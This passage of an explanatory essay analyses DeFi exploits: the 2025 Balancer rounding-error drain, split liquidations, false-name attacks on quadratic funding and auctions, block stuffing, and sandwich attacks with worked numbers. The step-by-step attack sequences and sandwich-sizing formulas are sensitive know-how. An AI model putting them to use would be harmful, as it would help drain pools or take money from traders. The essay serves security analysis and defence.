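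Two of ether's smallest units are not worth stealing, because each is a billionth of a billionth of an ether and every extra action uses gas. If an extra action costs g, splitting one action into n parts is profitable only if it saves more than (n − 1)g. Trail of Bits, a security firm that had reviewed the code of the exchange Balancer, writes in *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) that the industry did not see rounding as a significant risk in 2021. That was reasonable as long as the parts were expensive and a single unit was worthless, but the person who attacked Balancer in 2025 found a way around both conditions.

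### A formula that splitting cannot beat

The constant-product pool passes the test if its arithmetic is exact. In the earlier example, with 1,000 A, 1,000 B and no fee, splitting a sale of 100 A changed nothing. With a 0.3% fee that stays in the pool, one sale of 100 A brings 90.661 B, while two sales of 50 A bring a total of 90.655 B. The fee from the first sale adds 0.15 A to the reserves, which slightly lowers the price the pool pays for A in the second.

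Angeris and Chitra (2020) proved in *Improved Price Oracles* that splitting a trade can't increase the trader's maximum profit in a large class of pools. Let S(R) be the set of all reserves that one permitted trade can reach from the reserves R. A pool is "path deficient" if no trade ever brings new reserves within reach, so that S(R′) lies inside S(R) for every R′ in S(R). A single trade can therefore reach any reserves that a series of trades can. Since the trader gains what the pool loses, profit depends only on the starting and final reserves, so the series can't earn more than the best single trade. With a percentage fee, the pool is strictly path deficient, and splitting the best trade reduces the profit.

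Their proof covers Uniswap's constant product, a weighted version that Balancer used, and the formula of Curve, an exchange for tokens of nearly equal value. It also establishes a lower bound on the reserves, so no series of trades can drain such a pool.

But the proof assumes exact arithmetic. For a constant-product pool that works in whole units and charges no fee, *Formal State-Machine Models for Uniswap v3 Concentrated-Liquidity AMMs* (2025) proves that each swap changes the product of the reserves by no more than an upper limit on the size of one reserve. As a fraction of the product, the error from one swap is at most about 1 divided by the size of the other reserve. This is negligible if the other reserve holds a billion billion units, but if it holds 18, a single swap can be off by more than 5%.

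### Balancer's stable pools

Balancer is a set of contracts on Ethereum and several other networks. On 3 November 2025 an attacker emptied many of its Composable Stable Pools. These pools use a formula based on Curve's and hold tokens whose values stay close together, such as ether and osETH. An osETH represents staked ether, which is locked up to help run the network. Staked ether earns rewards, so one osETH was worth about 1.0581 ether by then.

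A pool uses its reserves to calculate a number D that represents its total value. Depositors receive pool tokens as a record of their share. According to BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2025), the price of a pool token is roughly D divided by the number of pool tokens. If D falls, so does the price, even if almost nothing has been taken from the pool.

Balancer let people trade a pool's own tokens inside the pool, so buying them worked as a deposit and selling them worked as a withdrawal. People could also batch many swaps together, and Balancer settled what they owed only at the end. In the middle of a batch, a person could owe the pool tokens they had never owned, much as with a flash loan.

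Before calculating a price, the pool multiplied every amount by the token's exchange rate to put all amounts in common units, then rounded the result down. This was the wrong direction to round when a trader specified the amount to withdraw, because the pool recorded a smaller withdrawal than the real one and charged too little for it.

Verichains' *Balancer Exploit* traces one such swap. The attacker asked for 17 of the smallest units of osETH. The pool multiplied this by 1.0581, which gives 17.99, and rounded the result down to 17, about 5.5% too little. For 50 units, it would record 52 instead of 52.91, an error of 1.7%. For one whole osETH, which is a billion billion units, the error is negligible.

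Balancer's programmers knew about this. They wrote in a code comment that this was the only place where rounding always went the same way, because its impact was "expected to be minimal". They were right at the time, because the multiplication only adjusted for the number of decimal places, and multiplying by 1,000,000,000,000 leaves no fraction to drop.

In July 2021 a new type of pool began to include the exchange rate in the multiplication. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the security firm OpenZeppelin, found the same change in two more types from that September, one of which became the Composable Stable Pool. Whoever wrote the comment had anticipated the problem, adding that there was no rounding error unless somebody replaced the function that supplied the multiplier. Brener and colleagues place this caveat in an earlier version of the code, while Certora's *Breaking Down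 the Balancer Hack* (2025) and BlockSec quote it as part of the exploited version. Either way, each rule was harmless on its own, and nobody revisited the rounding rule when adding the exchange-rate rule.

### Why the attacker emptied the pool first

Suppose a pool is worth 1,000 ether and depositors hold 1,000 pool tokens, so each token is worth 1 ether. An attacker who owns no pool tokens sells 999 of them to the pool in a batch and takes out 999 ether. The pool has 1 ether left and its records show 1 pool token outstanding, so the price is still 1 ether per token.

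The attacker then uses a rounding error to remove half of what is left. This moves only half an ether, but it halves the price of a pool token. The attacker buys back the 999 tokens for 499.5 ether, settles the debt and keeps about 500 ether. The depositors still have their 1,000 tokens, which are now worth half as much.

Emptying the pool made the reserves so small that a fraction of a unit mattered, and a loss on the tiny remainder could then set the price of everything else. According to Brener and colleagues, swaps that shifted a full pool's balances that far would have failed a check in the formula.

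CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis* follows one real batch in a pool of ether and wstETH, another token for staked ether, whose exchange rate was 1.2181. The attacker first sold 6,825.6 pool tokens and took out 4,270.8 wstETH and 1,977.1 ether, leaving exactly 100 billion of the smallest units of each. That sounds like a lot, but it is a ten-millionth of one token. Then came a cycle of three swaps:

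1. The attacker bought all but 5 of the pool's 100 billion units of wstETH and paid about 222 trillion units of ether.
2. The attacker bought 4 of the last 5 units for another 162 trillion. At the exchange rate these 4 units counted as 4.87, but the pool recorded 4.
3. The attacker sold 6,669 units of wstETH back to the pool for 380 trillion units of ether, which returned nearly everything spent in the first two swaps.

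The second swap caused the loss. Prices rise steeply as a reserve approaches zero, so the last 4 units cost almost three quarters as much as the 100 billion before them, and even a fraction of a unit makes a large difference to the price. The pool charged for a purchase that would leave 2 scaled units in the reserve, but the purchase left 1.2. A constant-product pool with 6 units on one side and 1,000 on the other would charge 2,000 for a purchase that left 2 units and 4,000 for one that left 1.2. Balancer used a different formula, but its prices also rose steeply near zero.

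After 25 repetitions, the pool's 100 billion units of each token had shrunk to 299 units of wstETH and 6.6 billion of ether. The attacker then bought 6,846 pool tokens for 11 wstETH and 13.2 ether and paid off the debt with 20 tokens left over. The profit from this one pool was about 4,260 wstETH and 1,964 ether. The attacker had paid roughly 0.4% of what they received for the pool tokens at the start, as if each of the 25 rounds had cut the price by a fifth.

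The batch also removed the usual obstacle to splitting, because all the swaps shared a single transaction. The extra gas for each swap was trivial next to the gain, and nobody else could trade in between. In *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation*, Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) count 65 operations in a batch. CertiK and BlockSec both give 25 cycles, which at three swaps each would make 75 swaps, plus those at the beginning and end. Both counts are far higher than whoever wrote "minimal" had in mind.

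The attacker split the Balancer theft into two transactions. The first recorded the profit only as a credit in Balancer's internal accounts, and the second withdrew it. BlockSec suggests the attacker did this to avoid detection, since a transaction that pays nobody looks harmless. Verichains thinks the split kept automated traders from copying the attack and running it first, which is compatible with BlockSec's explanation.

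### The reviews and the earlier warning

OpenZeppelin had audited earlier versions of Balancer V2 twice in 2021, from February to March and from August to September. Brener and colleagues point out that neither audit covered the vulnerable pool types. The first type had appeared in July, between the audits. Another was added to the code during the second audit, and the ancestor of the Composable Stable Pool was added ten days after that audit ended. OpenZeppelin has an obvious interest in this account, but the account gives exact dates and versions that anyone can check.

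In October 2021, Trail of Bits found the rounding problem in the linear pool, another of the affected types, but could not tell whether anyone could exploit it there and reported it with "undetermined severity". When it reviewed the Composable Stable Pools in September 2022, the stable-pool math library was outside the agreed scope. Certora proved in the same year that nobody could create pool tokens without adding assets, but the attacker did not need to do that. Four firms reviewed Balancer V2, each looking at different parts.

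Immunefi's *Balancer Rounding Error Bugfix Review* describes a flaw in Balancer's linear pools that a researcher known as GothicShanon89238 reported in August 2023. These pools traded a token against a wrapped version of it that was worth more. Because of rounding, a person could buy one unit of the wrapped token for one unit of the ordinary one. The pools charged no fee while they were in balance and let people owe pool tokens within a batch. An attacker could therefore empty a pool, repeatedly make the one-unit swap, and repay the debt at a reduced price.

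That is almost exactly what happened two years later. Balancer paid the researcher $1 million and urged depositors to leave, which cut the money at risk from $242 million to $40 million. Five days after the public warning, an attacker took $2.1 million of what remained, according to Rekt's *Balancer* (2023). BlockSec's *Tiny Rounding Down, Big Fund Losses* (2023) notes that the theft also relied on a second bug, which reset a rate when the supply of pool tokens reached zero, and that Balancer considered this bug more serious. Perhaps that drew attention away from the rounding, but nobody could call its effect minimal after August 2023, and the stable pools used the same scaling function.

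### What the attack cost

The published totals run from about $116 million to more than $128 million, partly because they were counted at different times. Rekt's *Balancer* reports that Lookonchain, a service that tracks transfers between accounts, had counted $116.6 million within minutes of its first estimate, while the attack was still going on. The security firm PeckShield's running tally later reached $128.64 million.

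The totals also cover different things. CertiK attributes about $113 million to Balancer itself and smaller amounts to two exchanges that ran copies of its code, Beets ($3.8 million) and Bex ($12.4 million). Rekt traced about $111 million to the main attacker and suggests that copycats and smaller networks may explain the remaining $17 million. The first copycat appeared 53 minutes after the attack began, because the attacker had published a helper contract that did the difficult arithmetic. Balancer could pause its newest pools, but its window for pausing the older ones had expired.

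Some of the stolen money was recovered. Bex ran on Berachain, a network whose operators halted it and rewrote its recent history, this time without a month of debate. The operator of a trading bot had already intercepted the money there and agreed to return it. At StakeWise, which issues osETH, a group of seven keyholders canceled stolen tokens and issued new ones to an address its organization controlled. According to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026), this recovered $20.7 million. The paper also credits Sonic Labs with freezing suspected attackers' accounts within two hours, though CertiK reports that the thief got around the freeze.

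CertiK estimates the loss after freezes and returns at $96.4 million. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) reports that about $45 million of more than $125 million was recovered, which would leave a loss of about $80 million. Balancer itself had only about $8 million to distribute to depositors, according to The Block's *Balancer plans to distribute $8 million in recovered funds*.

### Other contracts with too few units

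The same problem can arise in any contract that issues shares, if few exist. A vault, for example, pools deposits, invests them and gives depositors shares. Mancino and Pennella (2026), in *A Systematization of Knowledge on DeFi Vaults*, give the usual formulas. If the vault has A assets and S shares, a deposit of d receives d·S/A shares, and s shares are worth s·A/S.

Suppose a vault has 1,000 tokens and only 2 shares, one of them yours. Each share is worth 500 tokens. The holder of the other share asks to withdraw 999 tokens, which should cost 1.998 shares, but the vault rounds this down to 1. The withdrawal goes through and leaves your share worth 1 token. If the vault had two million shares, the same rounding error would have cost you less than a thousandth of a token.

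Trail of Bits reports that a rounding flaw let attackers drain the lender Hundred Finance in 2023, and that the same flaw later struck other lenders, including Sonne Finance in 2024. Rekt also lists the exchange Bunni among the victims of similar attacks in 2025. Compilers do little to prevent such flaws. Rezaei and colleagues explain that Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts, has since version 0.8 stopped any calculation whose result is too large for its storage space. But the program keeps running when a calculation drops a fraction, because that is how whole-number division works.

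One remedy is to keep the numbers large. If a contract refuses any action that would leave fewer than a million units in a reserve, rounding an amount of that size by less than one unit changes it by less than a millionth. This costs honest users almost nothing, because a million of ether's smallest units is worth far less than a cent. Trail of Bits recommends going further by writing down what must hold across a whole series of operations and testing it. It argues that the rule "rounding must favor the protocol" is no longer enough, because it applies to only one operation at a time.

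### Limits on a single action

Splitting an action can also defeat a limit. If a rule allows at most L per action but doesn't limit the number of actions, someone can reach a total of nL by taking n actions. The ten-part takeover that The DAO's critics described used this kind of gap, since each of the ten payments looked modest.

Lending services are a less obvious example. A liquidator's reward comes out of the borrower's collateral, as it did at Euler, so some lenders let a liquidator repay at most half the debt in one liquidation. The limit is meant to restore the account to health without taking more collateral than necessary.

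For example, a borrower might owe 1,000 against collateral worth 1,200. The lender counts collateral at 80% of its value, or 960, which is less than the debt, so anyone may liquidate the account. A liquidator who repays the maximum of 500 receives collateral worth 550, including a 10% bonus, and earns 50. The account then has a debt of 500 and collateral worth 650. That collateral counts as 520, which covers the debt, so nobody can liquidate the account again.

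A cleverer liquidator starts with less:

1. Repay 300 and receive 330. The debt is now 700 and the collateral 870, which counts as 696. The account is still slightly unhealthy.
2. Repay half of the remaining debt, 350, and receive 385.

The liquidator has repaid 650 and earned 65, in a single transaction if they wish. The borrower has paid 30% more than under one liquidation at the limit. Qin, Zhou and colleagues analysed this strategy in *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* (2021). For a debt D, collateral C, a counting factor t and a bonus b, the first repayment has to stay below

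(D − tC) / (1 − t(1 + b)),

which is 333 here. Anything larger restores the account to health and closes off the second step.

Both steps obey the limit. Whether the result violates anyone's intent depends on what the limit was for. If the lender wanted to spare borrowers, a liquidator shouldn't be able to repay 65% of a debt when repaying 50% would have been enough. If the lender only wanted to keep a single liquidation from being too large for the market, the result is acceptable. One line in a written specification could have settled this, for instance that a liquidator may not repay more than half of what the borrower owed at the start of the block. Allowing only one liquidation of an account per block would also help, because the liquidator would have to wait to take the second step and a rival might take it first.

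Limits over time therefore work better than limits per action, as long as they apply to something the attacker can't multiply. The attacker can't multiply the borrower's account, because the debt is attached to it. But a liquidator could get around a limit on liquidators by using a new address for every step.

### One person, many accounts

Some rules are meant to treat many people differently from one person with the same amount of money. One example is quadratic funding, which Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed in 2018 to share out a subsidy among public projects. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts, and the subsidy covers the difference between that amount and the total gifts. If one account gives 100, the project receives 100 and no subsidy. If 100 accounts give 1 each, the sum of the square roots is 100 and the project receives 10,000.

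There is a good reason for this generosity. Suppose a project's total funding is F and person i, who gives gᵢ, gains Vᵢ(F) from it. A person who ignores everyone else's benefit gives until the last dollar is worth a dollar to them. Under an ordinary collection this leaves the project with too little, because nobody counts what their gift does for the others. Under the quadratic formula, an extra dollar from person i raises the funding by (√g₁ + √g₂ + … + √gₙ)/√gᵢ dollars. Person i therefore stops giving when

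Vᵢ′(F) = √gᵢ / (√g₁ + √g₂ + … + √gₙ).

The right-hand sides add up to 1 across everyone. The last dollar of funding is therefore worth one dollar to everyone combined, so the amount of funding is efficient.

But the formula treats each account as a separate person. A project owner who splits a gift of G equally among n accounts receives nG. With 100 dollars and 100 accounts, the owner receives 10,000 dollars, including the original 100. In practice, the subsidy comes from a fixed sum and the organizers scale down every project's share to fit, so most of the stolen money comes from honest projects.

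No change to the formula can fix this if the contract's only inputs are accounts and amounts. To make splitting useless, the formula must never let two gifts of 1 from different accounts bring in more than one gift of 2. But then two real people who give 1 each can't bring in more than one person who gives 2, which removes the reward for broad support. The designers have to give up that reward or find out who controls the accounts.

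Internet auctions had the same problem well before Ethereum, because a bidder could register under several email addresses. Suppose an auction sells two items, A and B, together or separately. It accepts the combination of bids with the highest total, and each winner pays the amount by which their presence reduces what the other bidders get. This design, called the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, is popular with theorists because, if each bidder uses only one name, nobody can do better than bid what the items are worth to them.

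One bidder offers 8 for items A and B together and has no use for either alone. A second bidder values the pair at only 5 and should lose, but opens two accounts, bids 8 for A from the first and 8 for B from the second, and wins with a total of 16. Each account pays only the amount by which its presence reduces the value the others get. Without the first account, the others could get at most 8. With it, they still get 8, from the second account's bid for B, so the first account pays nothing. By the same reasoning, the second account pays nothing either. The second bidder gets both items for free, even though the first bidder valued them more.

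*The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2004) proves that, in general, no auction of several items can both prevent bidders from gaining by using false names and always give the items to the people who value them most. The problem arises when some bidders want items only in combination. Bidders gain nothing from extra names if the items are substitutes for everyone, or if a single item goes to the highest bidder at the second-highest price. In the single-item auction, a bid from your second account can only raise the price you pay.

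The usual defense is to make accounts expensive by requiring a deposit, a passport or some other proof that each belongs to a different person. Suppose this check costs k dollars per account. In quadratic funding, a dishonest owner who splits a gift of G dollars gains up to another G dollars from each extra account, so the check deters the owner only if k is larger than G. A 5-dollar check stops an owner with 4 dollars to donate, but not one with 1,000 dollars. It also deters a real supporter who wanted to give 1 dollar, and the formula is supposed to attract small supporters. Checking documents makes false accounts much more expensive, but it reduces donors' privacy and excludes anyone who doesn't have the documents.

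Even a perfect check can only confirm that the accounts belong to different people. A project's owner can still pass the check by paying 100 strangers 20 dollars each and giving each of them another dollar to donate. That costs the owner 2,100 dollars and brings in up to 10,000.

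## Front-running and other profit from transaction order

When two sellers race to sell 100 A each into the pool of 1,000 A and 1,000 B, the earlier place in the block is worth about 15 B, so either seller could sensibly pay almost that much for it. Ethereum lets whoever produces a block choose the order of its transactions, and people have built a large business around this. Maximal extractable value, or MEV, is the profit available from choosing which transactions enter a block and in what order.

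### Buying a place in a block

A searcher runs a program that scans the public mempool for chances to profit. The oldest way to act on such a chance is to offer a higher fee. Until September 2022, miners produced Ethereum's blocks. Because block space was limited, they generally took the transactions that paid the most per unit of gas and ran those first.

In *Flash Boys 2.0*, Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) recorded bots bidding against each other for the same place in the transaction order. In one auction, the first bot offered 25.10 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit of gas. A rival entered 1.6 seconds later at 25.00 and raised its bid by 15% within 31 milliseconds. The first bot topped that bid 55 milliseconds later. A bot raises its bid by sending a new transaction with the same nonce. The ledger accepts only one transaction per nonce, so the bot pays for only one bid.

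Miners could read everyone's transactions and put their own in front without having to bid, so Daian and colleagues called the profit "miner extractable value". The M came to stand for "maximal" as other people gained the same power.

The network now picks one validator, the proposer, for each block. Most proposers don't assemble the block themselves. They buy a finished one through MEV-Boost, a system from the developer Flashbots. ESMA's *Maximal Extractable Value Implications for crypto markets* (2025), an analysis by the European Union's securities regulator, describes the steps:

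1. A searcher arranges several transactions in a fixed order, which may include a stranger's pending transaction, and bids in a sealed auction for this "bundle" to enter the next block.
2. A block builder combines bundles into the most profitable block it can and offers the proposer a payment for using it.
3. A relay shows the proposer what each block pays but hides the contents until the proposer has committed to one.
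4. The proposer signs the block that pays the most.

A searcher whose bundle loses the auction usually pays nothing. Searchers compete intensely, and ESMA reports that they often give 90% or more of their revenue to the proposer.

This market is highly concentrated. Öz, Sui and colleagues found that about 90% of Ethereum's blocks came through MEV-Boost and that three builders produced 80% of those between October 2023 and March 2024. In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) report that a single builder, Titan, produced nearly half of all blocks in the six months to April 2026.

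Ordinary users can also avoid the mempool by sending a transaction to builders through a private channel. This hides the transaction from people watching the mempool, but the builders can still read it.

### Displacement, insertion and suppression

Eskandari, Moosavi and Clark (2019), in *SoK: Transparent Dishonesty*, sort front-running by what the front-runner needs to happen to the victim's transaction.

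In a **displacement** attack, the front-runner doesn't care whether the victim's transaction runs afterwards. *Frontrunner Jones and the Raiders of the Dark Forest* (Torres, Camino and State, 2021) gives the example of a contract that pays a prize for solving a puzzle whose answer is hard to find but easy to check. When someone submits the answer, a bot copies it from the mempool and submits it with a higher fee, and the bot's owner collects the prize. Bots can do the same to thieves, which Verichains thought was why Balancer's attacker had split the theft into two transactions.

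A front-runner can also profit without copying a pending transaction exactly. For example, if a trader sends a transaction to cancel an offer of tokens at an old price, a front-runner who sees it can accept the offer before the cancellation takes effect.

In an **insertion** attack, the front-runner changes the contract's state and needs the victim's transaction to run afterwards. Suppose the cheapest offer for a token is 10 and Alice sends an order to buy at up to 12. A front-runner buys the token at 10 and offers it at 12, and Alice's order then buys it.

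**Suppression** delays the victim's transaction until it is too late. Eskandari and his co-authors found this in only one application, the gambling game Fomo3D. Players bought tickets, and each purchase added 30 seconds to a countdown. Whoever had bought last when the countdown reached zero won most of the pot. Many people thought the game would never end, because someone could always buy another ticket.

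The first round ended on 22 August 2018. With about three minutes left, the eventual winner bought a ticket and then flooded the network with transactions to a contract that only used up gas. A block could then hold 8 million units of gas, and buying a ticket took 300,000 to 500,000. *The Anatomy of a Block Stuffing Attack* (2018) follows the last blocks one by one. In one of them, three of the winner's transactions used all 8 million units at 501 gwei per unit, which cost about 4 ether.

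In the next block a rival bid more than 5,500 gwei and got first place, but had set the gas limit too low, so the purchase failed and still cost 2.1 ether. Nobody else managed to buy a ticket for 175 seconds, and the winner collected 10,469 ether, then worth about $2.1 million. Filling all twelve blocks in between would have cost around 48 ether. The rival tried again just after the deadline, but the first call after it closed the round, so the rival paid another 1.7 ether to award the pot to the winner.

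The winner obeyed the rule that the last buyer wins. It is hard to say whether the win went against anyone's intent, since the genre was known as "Exit Scam" and players were already using bots to outlast each other. But they don't seem to have enjoyed the result. Similar attacks ended the next two rounds, and the winners took 3,264 and then 376 ether as people stopped playing.

### A sandwich attack in numbers

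A sandwich attack is a form of insertion in which the attacker trades just before and just after the victim. Suppose the victim sends an order to sell 100 A to the no-fee pool of 1,000 A and 1,000 B.

1. The attacker sells 100 A first and receives 90.9 B. The pool now holds 1,100 A and 909.1 B.
2. The victim sells 100 A and receives 75.8 B instead of 90.9. The pool holds 1,200 A and 833.3 B.
3. The attacker sells the 90.9 B back to the pool and receives 118.0 A, which is 18.0 A more than they started with.

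A flash loan lasts for only one transaction, so the attacker needs 100 A of their own for the first step. But a bundle removes most of the risk, because the builder includes either all three transactions in that order or none of them.

The victim lost 15.2 B, and the attacker gained 18.0 A. If A and B trade one for one elsewhere, the attacker gained 2.9 more than the victim lost, and that difference came out of an arbitrageur's profit. After an ordinary sale of 100 A, an arbitrageur could buy those 100 A back for 90.9 B and make 9.1. After the sandwich, the pool has less cheap A left, so the arbitrageur makes only 6.2. The pool's depositors lose nothing, since the product of the reserves is still 1,000,000.

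Traders protect themselves with a slippage limit, the worst price they will accept before the trade is cancelled. With a 1% limit in this example, the victim must receive at least 90.0 B. The attacker can still gain 1.1 A by selling 5.3 A first, which lowers the amount the victim receives to exactly 90.0 B.

The limit determines the attacker's maximum gain. The attacker finishes with as much B as they started with, so the pool's B falls only by what the victim receives, *w*. To keep the product at 1,000,000, the pool must then hold 1,000,000 / (1,000 − w) of A. It had 1,000 A and the victim added 100, so whatever is missing from 1,100 belongs to the attacker:

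gain = 1,100 − 1,000,000 / (1,000 − w).

| Victim's slippage limit | Attacker sells first | Victim receives | Attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.3 A | 90.0 B | 1.1 A |
| 5% | 27.2 A | 86.4 B | 5.5 A |
| 10% | 56.7 A | 81.8 B | 10.9 A |
| none | 100 A | 75.8 B | 18.0 A |
| none | 1,000 A | 23.8 B | 75.6 A |

A victim who sets no price limit can lose almost the entire value of the trade to an attacker with enough money. Fees protect small trades, because the attacker pays the pool's fee twice. With a fee of 0.3%, a sandwich is profitable only if the victim sells more than about 0.3% of the reserve, which is 3 A in this example.

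*The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) describes a sandwich from 10 May 2025. The attacker spent 1.587 ether on a token called RATO just before a trader spent 0.83 ether on it. Immediately after the trade, the attacker sold the same tokens for 1.642 ether, for revenue of about $128. The trader received 157 million RATO instead of 167 million. That is 5.8% less, so a 5% slippage limit would have cancelled the trade.

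### How much people earn from ordering

Nobody knows the total profit made from transaction order. Researchers estimate it either by measuring how much block producers' balances grew, which includes ordinary fees, or by searching the ledger for patterns that look like maximal extractable value (MEV), which misses any patterns they did not think to look for.

Daian and colleagues made one of the first estimates of profit from transaction order in 2019. They counted only transactions that made several trades and left the trader with a gain in every asset involved. In one from November 2018, a bot bought an obscure token and sold it to somebody who had offered ten times the market price, apparently by mistyping. The transactions they counted had brought in over $6 million. The real total must have been higher, because they excluded every strategy that involved any risk.

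ESMA collects three later figures for Ethereum. Flashbots put proposers' earnings from September 2022 to June 2024 at 526,207 ether, or about $1.1 billion, including ordinary tips. EigenPhi, a data company, estimated $963 million in revenue and $417 million in profit from arbitrage and sandwiches between December 2022 and January 2025. Sorella Labs estimated $1.26 billion since September 2022, including arbitrage with conventional crypto exchanges. ESMA complains that EigenPhi and Sorella explain little about their methods, which makes the rough agreement between the totals weaker evidence that they are accurate.

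The Flashbots figure is only about 0.12% of the value traded on Ethereum's decentralized exchanges in the same period, but the buyer of RATO lost a much larger share than that. Income from MEV is very uneven. It rose about eightyfold over three days in March 2023, when the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank disturbed the price of a major token. Another study that ESMA cites found that a fifth of MEV operations brought in 72% of the revenue.

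In EigenPhi's data, sandwiches earned an average of $16.8 million a month before costs, against $20.2 million for arbitrage. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* uses the same company's data to count more than 4,400 sandwiches a day from October 2022 to September 2024. The two sandwich figures imply revenue of roughly $125 per sandwich, though their periods don't quite match.

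The most recent count of sandwich attacks, by Heimbach and colleagues, covers July 2023 to June 2026. They searched for accounts that bought and then resold nearly the same amount in one pool, with someone else's trade in between. To exclude ordinary traders who did this by chance, they kept only bots that made at least 100 sandwiches, profited from at least 60% of them, and used at least a quarter of their trades for sandwiches.

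By that definition, 195 bots carried out 1.79 million sandwich attacks against transactions in Ethereum's public mempool, or about 1,600 a day. The median profit was around $10, far below the average from EigenPhi's data, which would make sense if a few attacks earn most of the money. The number of attacks fell sharply from late 2024.

The count depends heavily on the definition. The largest bot made 985,291 of these attacks, but they accounted for only 29% of its trades. If the definition had required attacks to make up a third of a bot's trades instead of a quarter, that bot would have been excluded and the total would have been about 760,000.

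The largest sums are on Solana, a rival network that has no public mempool like Ethereum's. Heimbach and colleagues found that 8,631 bots carried out 28.0 million sandwich attacks there and made $345 million after fees. The count ranges from 15.6 million to 34.9 million depending on how strict the threshold is, and even the low figure is far above Ethereum's.

### Sandwiches on private transactions

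Attackers began sending transactions through private channels before most of their victims did. ESMA reports that a 2021 study by Qin, Zhou and Gervais found that 32% of sandwich attacks reached miners privately. Ordinary traders have since started using private channels too. Heimbach and colleagues report that the share of Ethereum trades visible in the public mempool before execution fell from 60% in mid-2023 to under 20% in mid-2026.

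Hiding a transaction gives it strong but incomplete protection. The same researchers found 30,607 sandwiches on private Ethereum transactions over the three years. Seven bots carried them out, and similarities in their code and setup suggest that they have one owner. The profit after fees was only about $255,000. These attacks were less precise than public sandwiches, which typically have no other transactions between their parts. In the private ones, the median gap was 58 transactions before the victim and 131 after. The attacker apparently knew that a trade was coming but not where in the block it would land.

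Some of the information may come from order-flow auctions, which show a user's private transaction to searchers. The searchers bid for the right to trade immediately after it, and the user gets part of the proceeds. The auctions reject bids that would front-run or sandwich the user. About 63% of the victims appeared in the records of at least one of these services.

Two of the services are safer alone than together, which is another case of rules interacting. MEVBlocker mixes real transactions with decoys and removes the slippage limit. MEV-Share lets users choose which details to reveal and disguises the transaction's identifying code by applying a one-way formula to it a second time. A searcher who watches both can apply that formula to every code on MEVBlocker and look for the result on MEV-Share. A match shows that the transaction is real, which neither service reveals alone, and lets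 the searcher combine what the two services reveal about it.

Of the victims whose service is known, 28% had used both services. Heimbach and colleagues consider the matching plausible but cannot prove that the attacker did it. One of them works at Flashbots, which runs MEV-Share, but they still criticize it in their account.

Private transactions can also become public by accident. Ethereum sometimes discards a block that arrived too late, and by then everybody has seen its contents. Bots sandwiched 2,875 private transactions exposed in this way. When the transactions had also reached the public mempool, many bots competed for them, attackers paid 76% of the gross profit in fees, and the median attack earned one cent. When the transactions had not reached the mempool, attackers paid 11% in fees and the median attack earned $37. The victim loses money in both cases, and competition among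 attackers mainly changes who receives it.

Three wallets on the network Base sold similar amounts of ether about every two minutes, more than 230 times in all, each time for a different token. A bot placed its trades in the neighbouring blocks, seemingly without needing a leak, presumably because its owner had noticed the pattern.

### Whether ordering profits break a rule

Ethereum has no rule that the first person to send a transaction should be the first to trade. ESMA explains that a decentralized network has no single queue and no timestamp that everyone can trust, so there is no official order for a front-runner to violate. Anyone may pay a higher fee to get ahead. By Sirer's standard, a hack requires a specification, so this kind of front-running is not a hack.

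Some profits from transaction order also reward useful work. The sale of 100 A leaves A about 17% cheaper in the pool than elsewhere, so the next seller there would get a worse price. Arbitrageurs race to buy the cheap A, which pushes its price back up, and they take nothing from the first seller, who has already been paid. Liquidators also race, because only the first one earns the reward, and their speed benefits lenders.

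ESMA calls MEV a "zero-sum game", although it says in the same article that arbitrage and liquidations make these markets more efficient. The description fits sandwich attacks much better than it fits those two. A sandwich attacker leaves the pool's price slightly closer to the outside price, but an arbitrageur would have closed the gap completely without making the victim's trade worse.

Defenders of front-running also argue that the mempool is public. In 1977, US regulators defined front-running as trading on "non-public information" about a large pending order, and the typical offender was a broker who bought ahead of a client. A searcher who reads the mempool is using public information and does not act for a client.

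ESMA replies that some people do have an advantage. The operators of the nodes and private relays that receive users' transactions see them before anyone else, and the people who run trading websites may too. The proposer also has a monopoly, for a few seconds, over what enters the block and in what order. This is a good argument for holding those people to a broker's standards. It is less convincing against a searcher who uses only the public mempool, though such a searcher still relies on buying a place in the block from someone with that monopoly.

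The case against sandwiching private transactions is stronger. An order-flow auction has an explicit rule against it, and users choose the service partly because of that rule. A searcher who exploits the information anyway violates both a specification and an obvious intent. The case against the bot on Base is the weakest, because if it really relied on a pattern in past trades, it used only public information and nobody had promised its victims anything.

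Regulators have not settled whether MEV is market abuse. In 2024, ESMA proposed rules that described it as a possible sign of market abuse, and Ledger Insights' *Does the EU's MiCA law ban MEV crypto transactions?* noted that crypto firms would have to report it. The investment firm Paradigm objected that ESMA had misunderstood how MEV works, according to CryptoSlate's *Paradigm urges ESMA to reconsider stance toward MEV*. ESMA's guidelines for national supervisors still name MEV and front-running among the practices specific to blockchains, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) reports. Britain's regulator has said only that opinions differ on whether MEV amounts to market manipulation. ESMA also notes the irony that US prosecutors charged two brothers with tricking sandwich bots but did not charge the bots' owners.

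### What a slippage limit consents to

A trader who sets a limit of 1% agrees in the signed transaction to accept as little as 90.0 B, and receives that amount after the sandwich. If the trader agreed to the price, it is fair to ask what grounds there are for complaint.

Losses like this also occur in ordinary trading. If an honest stranger had happened to sell 5.3 A a moment earlier, the trader would have received the same 90.0 B, and nobody would call that sale theft. The pool's code can't distinguish the two sales, because the only visible difference is that the attacker buys the A back afterwards.

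But honest strangers trade in both directions. If one had instead spent 5.3 B on A just before the sale, the trader would have received 91.8 B. Over many trades these effects roughly cancel out, and the trader receives about 90.9 B on average. If an attacker always pushes the price to the limit, the trader receives 90.0 B every time. A trader who accepts a limit accepts the risk of an unlucky price, but does not agree to let someone deliberately cause the worst permitted price.

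The trader can't avoid the problem by choosing a very tight limit either. At 0.1%, an honest sale of half an A is enough to cancel the trade, and the trader usually pays a fee for the failed attempt and has to try again. To get the trade through, the trader has to leave some room, and the attacker can use all of it.

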